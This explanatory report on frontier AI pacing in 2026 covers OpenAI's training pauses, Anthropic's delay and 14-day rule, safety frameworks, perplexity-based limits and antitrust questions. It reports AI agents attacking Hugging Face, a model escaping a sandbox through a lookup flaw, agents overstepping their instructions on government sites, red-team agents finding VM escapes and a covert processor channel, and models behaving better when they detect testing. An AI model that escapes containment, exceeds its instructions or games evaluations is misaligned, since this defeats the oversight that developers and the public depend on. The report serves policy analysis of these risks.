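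A developer can also sell a model while blocking its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic did this with Fable 5. In September, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Ordinary customers still get most of the benefit, and the developer keeps most of the revenue. But the protection depends on how well the classifiers detect misuse, and by late November Anthropic was withholding new frontier models from general release until it got better at detecting it.

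None of these restrictions protects the weights from theft. A thief who gets into the developer's network can copy a model whether or not it is on sale, and an unreleased one may be more valuable. According to Freedom Bunker, people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic say that both have unreleased models far more capable than any they have sold.

Accidents can happen inside a company even when a model has no customers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Freedom Bunker also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs in late July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepts that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. To reduce that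 risk, a company has to change how it trains and tests models, or stop for a while.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it suspended many experiments in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to sell. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

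OpenAI used the time to isolate its experiments from each other and from the internet, and to monitor many more of them. Its new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and are expected to stop the experiment if they can't. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, and unlike a two-week pause, this increase lasts as long as the monitoring does.

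These measures did not prevent the next escape. OpenAI had replaced the live internet with an "offline world" of saved web pages where models could learn to browse. On 20 September, a model escaped through an error in how the system looked up internet addresses. It reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI paused its frontier training and resumed it on 1 October, according to a company post quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

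Outsiders learned of this pause several days after the escape. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported it alongside other incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing those incidents, which made them look like the cause. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

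The September pause lasted about 11 days but led to security improvements. OpenAI used teams of its own agents to attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape the virtual machines that separate programs from each other, and a hidden way for agents to communicate through the processor. They found no route to the internet that they could easily use without being detected by the monitors. OpenAI fixed many of the problems and now trains its frontier models with no live internet access.

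The company also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

Anthropic was less cautious than OpenAI about training over the summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that while OpenAI was slowing down in August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, citing Axios, says Anthropic did suspend some hacking tests and high-risk training environments that month, then resumed most of the training after tightening its controls.

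On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is meanwhile moving more than 100 extra staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Mathur also reports that Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

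A delay like this protects against more dangers than restricted release does, because nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist, and it cannot escape from a test. But the protection lasts only as long as the delay, unless the company uses the time to make lasting improvements. Meanwhile, a state can still try to steal the company's older models.

Amodei called the delay "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The six-week delay equals 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese models, and could be half or more of a lead over OpenAI or Google. It probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks, since the company can keep improving its existing models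 and preparing the next one.

Anthropic's other new restriction is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting it help with research to make future models more capable. This gives staff time to study the new model before it can influence the next one. Otherwise, a flaw such as a tendency to cheat or hide mistakes could spread to later models through the code and training material the new model produced.

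The rule slows a fast cycle more than a slow one. If each generation takes 60 days to build with its predecessor's help, the wait reduces output from about six generations a year to about five. If automation cuts the building time to 10 days, the wait reduces output from about 36 generations a year to 15. There could never be more than 26 generations a year, however quickly models could build each other. Amodei compares such waiting periods to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. He calls Anthropic's version an experiment and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

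At the current pace, 14 days changes little, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. The rule also exempts work on alignment, security and safety, which makes sense because the new model may be the best tool for finding its own flaws or repairing the company's defences. But much work is hard to classify, and Anthropic decides whether it is exempt. Better training environments, for example, can make a model both safer and more capable, as can a program that catches errors in its reasoning.

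### Promises tied to what models can do

In a safety framework, a company promises what it will do if its tests show that a model has become dangerous. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls these promises "if-then commitments". The company sets a capability threshold, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards it must have in place if a model crosses it. This lets the developer move fast while its models are fairly harmless and take on the burden of extra safeguards only when tests show they are needed.

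Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains how Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked in 2025. A model at the policy's second safety level could describe how to make a biological weapon, but no more reliably or fully than a web search. A model at the third level could significantly help a person with basic technical training make one. Before releasing such a model, Anthropic had to protect its weights better and block dangerous answers. If it couldn't do so in time, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release.

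In February 2025, safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might have reached the third level. Amodei ordered more tests while he was also closing a large investment round. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. The policy worked as intended, but it was never tried in the harder case, in which the tests confirm the danger and the safeguards are months away.

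OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached "Critical" in hacking. It applied its strictest isolation to work involving the model and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Much of that work stopped until staff could move it to more secure systems. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI said it would soon make the model generally available. The threshold slowed Astra somewhat and changed how OpenAI built and sold it, but did not stop it. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed a broader approach than the framework provided.

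Google's Frontier Safety Framework is similar, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. All three companies have included provisions that let them depart from their commitments if competitors proceed without equivalent safeguards.

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not meet its own safety standards. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version covered a much more ordinary situation, in which any other developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, though it would say so openly and press the American government to regulate.

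In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell short. Its policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. That revision promised a delay mainly if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Its first framework, from December 2023, had no such clause. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the other developer. Google's February 2025 framework was less specific, and said that Google's adoption of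 the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

These clauses are reasonable where the danger is misuse by customers. If a rival already sells a model that will help make a virus more dangerous, a would-be attacker whom Anthropic refuses can go to the rival instead, as the biology customers of one Claude reseller did. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents. If one company's model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, a second company running an equally risky model raises the total to nearly 10%.

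Another danger is that each company relaxes its safeguards because another has. A careless developer in China could give one American company a reason to lower its safeguards, and that company would then give the others the same reason. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it could lower its safeguards, but not how many times. There is so far no public record of OpenAI announcing that it has used the clause.

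Karnofsky expected frameworks to be vague and to change often, and thought that publishing rough promises early and improving them would work faster than waiting for perfect ones. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether the revisions resolve the open questions. Companies have revised them often, and the frameworks now cover more dangers in more detail. But the revisions have consistently given companies more freedom when competitors don't follow.

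California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for that law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for regulators and another to guide its real decisions.

### Short delays on the company's own terms

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, makes the most detailed case against Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin, and Anthropic itself decides when its safety work is good enough. It had also disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its share prospectus on 26 October, then presented it as leadership on safety 11 days after its shares began trading. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products to customers,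 including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

The blog's author concedes that a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, and so believes that Anthropic really did postpone something. It is harder to rule out that the company would have been late anyway, as one critic quoted by Freedom Bunker alleged. The transfer of more than 100 staff is better evidence that it chose to delay, since a company that was merely behind schedule would be unlikely to take senior engineers off model development.

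Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that investors did not see the delay as a serious cost, and it does not show whether Amodei ordered the delay for publicity. A company can profit from a precaution and still have good reasons for it. The incentive matters more for future decisions, because a company that restrains itself partly for its reputation has less reason to do so when the restraint is expensive and nobody notices.

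Anthropic answers the charge that it keeps releasing models by saying it never promised to stop. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC. This position is consistent with what Amodei has written, but it makes the policy hard to test. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if a six-week delay stopped all progress, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks did at the old speed.

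In October, according to ifeng, the campaigner Nathan Calvin had made the broader accusation that Anthropic simply wanted to reach superintelligence first. He listed nine things the company had done in the past year, including placing enormous orders for computing power, letting Claude lead 26% of its research and development, and changing its safety commitments. He argued that Anthropic's staff would have condemned OpenAI for the same conduct.

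Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) mentions the refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control and the four months that Anthropic held Mythos back. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. This is his best example, because the model was finished, customers would have paid for it, and the defenders who used it in the meantime found thousands of flaws. Both lists can be accurate, since Anthropic has given up months of sales for safety and has also invested on a scale that makes sense only for a company trying to stay in front.

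Other critics think that even sincere restraint by one company is far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find that out. Anthropic has not publicly named a test result that would oblige it to stop for good, and its own staff would interpret any warning. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

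## Proposals for developers to slow down together

A company cannot slow its rivals by slowing down alone, so in the second half of 2026 the leading American developers began to propose limits that would apply to all of them. Anthropic wants Congress to set these limits. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on them and has left the role of governments open.

### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading laboratories kept training. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the letter's supporters.

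Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

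This is a good argument about alignment research, but it overlooks other uses of the time. A developer that had started building secure data centres in 2023 would be better protected against theft now.

The next major appeal came from employees of frontier developers, who published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) also lists Google, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines among the signatories' employers.

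The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the safety writer Daniel Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

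OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That may help explain why so many senior people could sign it and why it committed none of their employers to anything.

On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Around the same time, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

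### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out a three-step plan. He does not think the steps must happen strictly in order, and he expects some to be much harder than others.

In the first step, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR. They would have lasting access, much like an employee's, and would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. If a company says it isolates risky experiments from the internet, for example, an embedded evaluator could look at the network settings and talk to the engineers, which someone who tests only the finished model could not do. As a precedent, Amodei cites the government supervisors who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

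Anthropic committed to this step alone and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. *L'AI fa paura, freniamo*, from the Italian site Secondo Piano News, reports that Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because both have valuable secrets to protect. This is a real difficulty, since an evaluator with full access is one more person a hostile state could bribe or blackmail. Evaluators would need the same vetting as the staff they watch.

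In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that he would start with voluntary standards because laws take time and AI is advancing very quickly. Evaluators matter here too, because a developer is more likely to keep to a limit if it is confident that its competitors are doing so.

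In the third step, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In January, Amodei argued that slowing down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on. In September, he published an essay calling for AI development to slow down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, calls the essay a turning point but describes the measures Anthropic took alone as modest. Amodei said he changed his mind because, since the summer, AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Neither makes authoritarian governments any more likely to slow down, so he still has to explain how democracies could do so without being overtaken. His answer relies heavily on keeping advanced chips from China.

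### Five principles for a law

Amodei's November essay turns the plan into an outline for American legislation. The fullest summary is *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), in the Japanese outlet Mynavi News.

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer would have to assess the risks before it released a frontier model, and also when it began training one or using one internally. It would have to disclose serious incidents.
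2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or outsiders it had authorised, would test the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require every covered company to admit them.
4. **A waiting period.** A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. The agency could extend the wait.
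5. **Pacing.** If a model reached a given level of ability without matching safety and security measures, the authorities could stop its training or deployment.

The rules on internal use are a big change from laws that apply only when a product goes on sale. A check before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Following every rule would not shield a careless company from liability. If it did, a company could treat the legal minimum as all the care it needed to take.

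The November proposals are for companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic defined the group more precisely in a June framework, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises. The framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

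A threshold based on computation goes out of date quickly. Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, so a threshold at that level would have missed most of them. Anthropic's framework calls for yearly reviews and an eventual move to thresholds based on what models can do.

### What a waiting period would limit

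If a company must wait 60 days after finishing each generation before using it to build the next, it can complete at most about six generations a year, or about four with a 90-day wait. These limits assume that a model could build its successor instantly. If building took 30 days, the limit would be about four a year with a 60-day wait and three with a 90-day wait.

The number of generations matters because improvements multiply. Suppose each generation makes research 50% faster than the one before. Four generations would make research about five times as fast, and six would make it about 11 times as fast. Anthropic's current wait of 14 days would allow up to 26 generations, which would make research almost 38,000 times as fast. Nobody has shown that research could speed up so steadily. The example shows only that a short wait does little to restrain a very fast cycle.

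A waiting period does not limit how much each generation improves on the last. A company that could train only four generations a year might put more computing power into each, making each jump harder for evaluators to study. A company might also try to evade the rule by using a half-trained model for research while delaying the declaration that training is complete, or by describing a major advance as a minor update. The agency would need its own test of when a model is "much more capable", and evaluators would need to see records of what the company's models were working on.

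A 90-day wait would put a company at a far greater disadvantage than Anthropic's 14-day wait. A company that waited that long while a rival did not could lose most of its lead, so Amodei wants a law and has not adopted the longer wait alone.

### OpenAI's proposal

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a shorter OpenAI proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

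Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Amodei's plan would mainly gain time for safety research, while OpenAI's would also require a decision about how intelligent AI should ever become, which Altman and Brockman say society must make. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future, and they want every frontier developer to promise the same.

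For the first limit, they would ask whether people can still monitor what a model does, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. To measure a model's capability, they favour perplexity, alongside other tests. Pachocki had argued for this measure on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it did not see in training. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

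exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the negative logarithms are ln 2, 2 ln 2, 3 ln 2 and 2 ln 2. They add up to 8 ln 2, so their average is 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. The exponential of that average is the perplexity, which here is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

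Researchers usually report the average before taking the exponential, which is 1.386 in this example, and call it log-perplexity or loss. Lower is better. Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's models on the company's own code, which is much more predictable than ordinary prose.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | about 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
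| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | about 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | about 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected in future | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | Unknown |

The differences look tiny, but abilities that nobody had predicted appeared along the way. Pachocki wants a limit mainly because he doesn't know which abilities will appear next. Developers can test only for dangers they have thought of. He also expects that AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics, and doubts that research on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

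He therefore proposes that developers commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he has not named the limit or a date.

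Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself. Developers train on different data and test on different texts, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task that people care about. It also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, such as the chain-of-thought reasoning that has made models much more capable. No text is perfectly predictable, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Near that floor, a very small drop in perplexity could mean a large gain in ability.

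Another difficulty is that perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose another model divides the text in the example into eight shorter tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. It assigns the text the same probability as the first model, 1 in 256, but its perplexity is 2 instead of 4. Developers could correct for this by measuring uncertainty per character. They could also agree on a common test text, but then they would have to keep it out of everyone's training data.

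According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through training after pretraining. A limit based on perplexity alone would have captured almost none of that improvement.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. His figures, given in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* by the Chinese technology site IT之家, compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of finished models into one score.

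| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 far more capable than GPT-4o but barely changed their loss. An agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130 and 140, respectively.

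Kaplan also expects companies to manipulate the measure once something important depends on it. For example, a developer that wanted to stay above the limit might train its model a little less on the kind of text used in the test, so that the model would predict that text worse but do most other things as well as before.

His remaining objection is that the limit could make models less safe. A company that can't improve its pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. OpenAI partly blamed such rewards for the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic also found less misalignment in its larger recent models. On its automated tests, where lower scores are better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them,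 so the larger ones may have scored better partly because they were better at behaving well during tests.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI is speeding up research. He would add embedded auditors and a waiting period before companies use a new model internally to build its successor.

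The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses later training and had proposed using it with other measurements. Kaplan's examples are still a strong case against making perplexity the main measure. Ordinary tests are also limited, because their scores stop rising once models answer nearly every question correctly. A limit triggered by either a loss of 0.88 or a capability score of 145 would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3.

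Governments or companies could cap the computing power that goes into improving models, rather than measure the models themselves. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work would count towards such a cap. Counting everything a company does would be the simplest rule, but it would also restrict safety research and customers' access. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some safety and product work, count doubtful cases as work on capabilities, and ignore activities that use little computing power. The cap would cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but it would become less effective as companies found ways to get more out of each chip.

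### The White House accord and the other companies

All the leading American developers have signed one joint commitment, but it doesn't limit how fast they may develop AI. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control.

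Each company training frontier models is to monitor them for dangerous abilities and prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and then an independent auditor check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text leaves open the possibility that the measures will later become law. Amodei signed, but said that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was still under discussion. He believes that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to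 the Greek site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The other proposals can still build on the accord. Outside auditors could later check whether a company complies with a limit as well as with its own controls. Altman has suggested using the companies' meetings to discuss perplexity.

Google, xAI and Meta have been less specific than Anthropic and OpenAI about how they would slow down. The standards body that Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July could coordinate a slowdown. Google has meanwhile kept up a fast pace, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

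Elon Musk, who founded xAI, responded to Amodei's September essay by saying "Dario is right". He described the White House arrangement as companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each grading only its own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. His agreement commits xAI to little until the company says what it would do differently.

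Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have both played down the fear of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. The accord's wording is closer to his position than to Amodei's, since it makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Some Meta employees signed the July statement as individuals.

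### How the plans differ

| Plan | Who sets the limit | Who checks | What happens to a violator | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September plan | Developers in democracies, with government support | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators report the breach | Frontier developers in democracies, then other countries |
| Amodei's five principles | Congress and a federal agency | The agency, authorised testers and embedded evaluators | The agency can block training, internal use or release | Companies at or near the frontier |
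| OpenAI's limits | Not settled; Pachocki wants an industry standard | Not settled | Not settled | Frontier developers |
| White House accord | Nobody; it has no limit on pace | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees | No legal penalty | The companies that signed |

OpenAI has left open how anyone would enforce its limits and what role governments would play. Outsiders cannot check its perplexity figures, because OpenAI measured them on its private code. Without inspectors, companies would have to trust each other's reports that they were within the limit. That might be enough if they mainly need assurance about each other. If they are in a true prisoner's dilemma, they also need a penalty, and only Amodei's five principles include one.

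None of these plans covers a Chinese developer unless its government agrees. They also would not cover a hostile state that has stolen a model or downloaded an open-weight one.

### Competition law

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The most obvious obstacle is competition law, which normally protects customers from companies that agree to compete less.

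In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal regardless of its benefits. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed not to train models beyond a certain level, a customer could argue that they had agreed to sell a worse product than competition would have produced. The companies could face criminal charges, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

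The companies might not be able to defend an agreement by saying that they acted for public safety. In 1978, a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and leaves exceptions to Congress. An agreement about AI training differs from a ban on competitive bids, so a court might examine its effects more closely, but few companies would want to be the first to test this in court.

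European Union law explicitly prohibits agreements to limit production or technical development. It exempts agreements whose benefits reach consumers and that restrict competition no more than necessary, but developers would have to prove that theirs qualified.

Much of what developers want to do together carries less legal risk. They can usually share information about dangerous flaws and develop common safety tests, as long as they don't discuss prices or product plans. A company can also delay its own model for its own reasons. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that laboratories could adopt individually, which is legally safer than signing a joint contract. But if the companies met, exchanged sensitive figures and then all stopped at the same limit, a court could infer an agreement. Pachocki notes that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures shows competitors more clearly where the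 company stands.

Congress could remove the obstacle with a narrow antitrust exemption that covers agreements on the pace of training, and perhaps on waiting periods, but leaves agreements on prices, wages and customers illegal. To keep the companies from using safety as a cover for a cartel, a government agency could approve each agreement, attend the meetings and publish the terms. The exemption could also expire unless Congress renewed it.

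The US Defense Production Act already lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives those companies a legal defence against competition lawsuits. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Its usual purpose is to increase production, so it is uncertain whether it could protect an agreement to slow down AI development. A US exemption also would not bind European courts.

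Amodei's five principles largely avoid the legal risk of agreements between competitors. If Congress imposes the same waiting period on every company, each can follow the law without agreeing to anything with the others. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, because the US Constitution protects their right to petition the government. OpenAI's common limits would need either legal protection or a government willing to impose them.

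### Who writes the rules, and why

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules for frontier developers favour companies with large legal teams, which could help write the rules and then use them to keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

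Anthropic's thresholds partly address the complaint about newcomers. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $50 million research budget would be exempt, however large its models. It would face the rules only once it became a large company, although investors might worry about that in advance. Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. Amodei wants the authorities to follow clear procedures before they block a model, and a law could add a right of appeal to the courts. An appeal would protect companies from a bad decision, but a slow one might leave a dangerous model running in the meantime.

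A bill that Anthropic had been working on shows why the company should not draft the law alone. Somebody leaked the bill in October. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Other critics suspect that Anthropic's calls for restraint were advertising for its stock market listing. The first essay appeared about two months before the shares began trading. But the proposals would bind Anthropic too, expose it to lawsuits and let an agency stop its most valuable work. Altman and Musk endorsed the first essay even though they compete with Anthropic for customers. The company's motives are a good reason to examine a bill's details, but they don't affect whether a 90-day wait would work.

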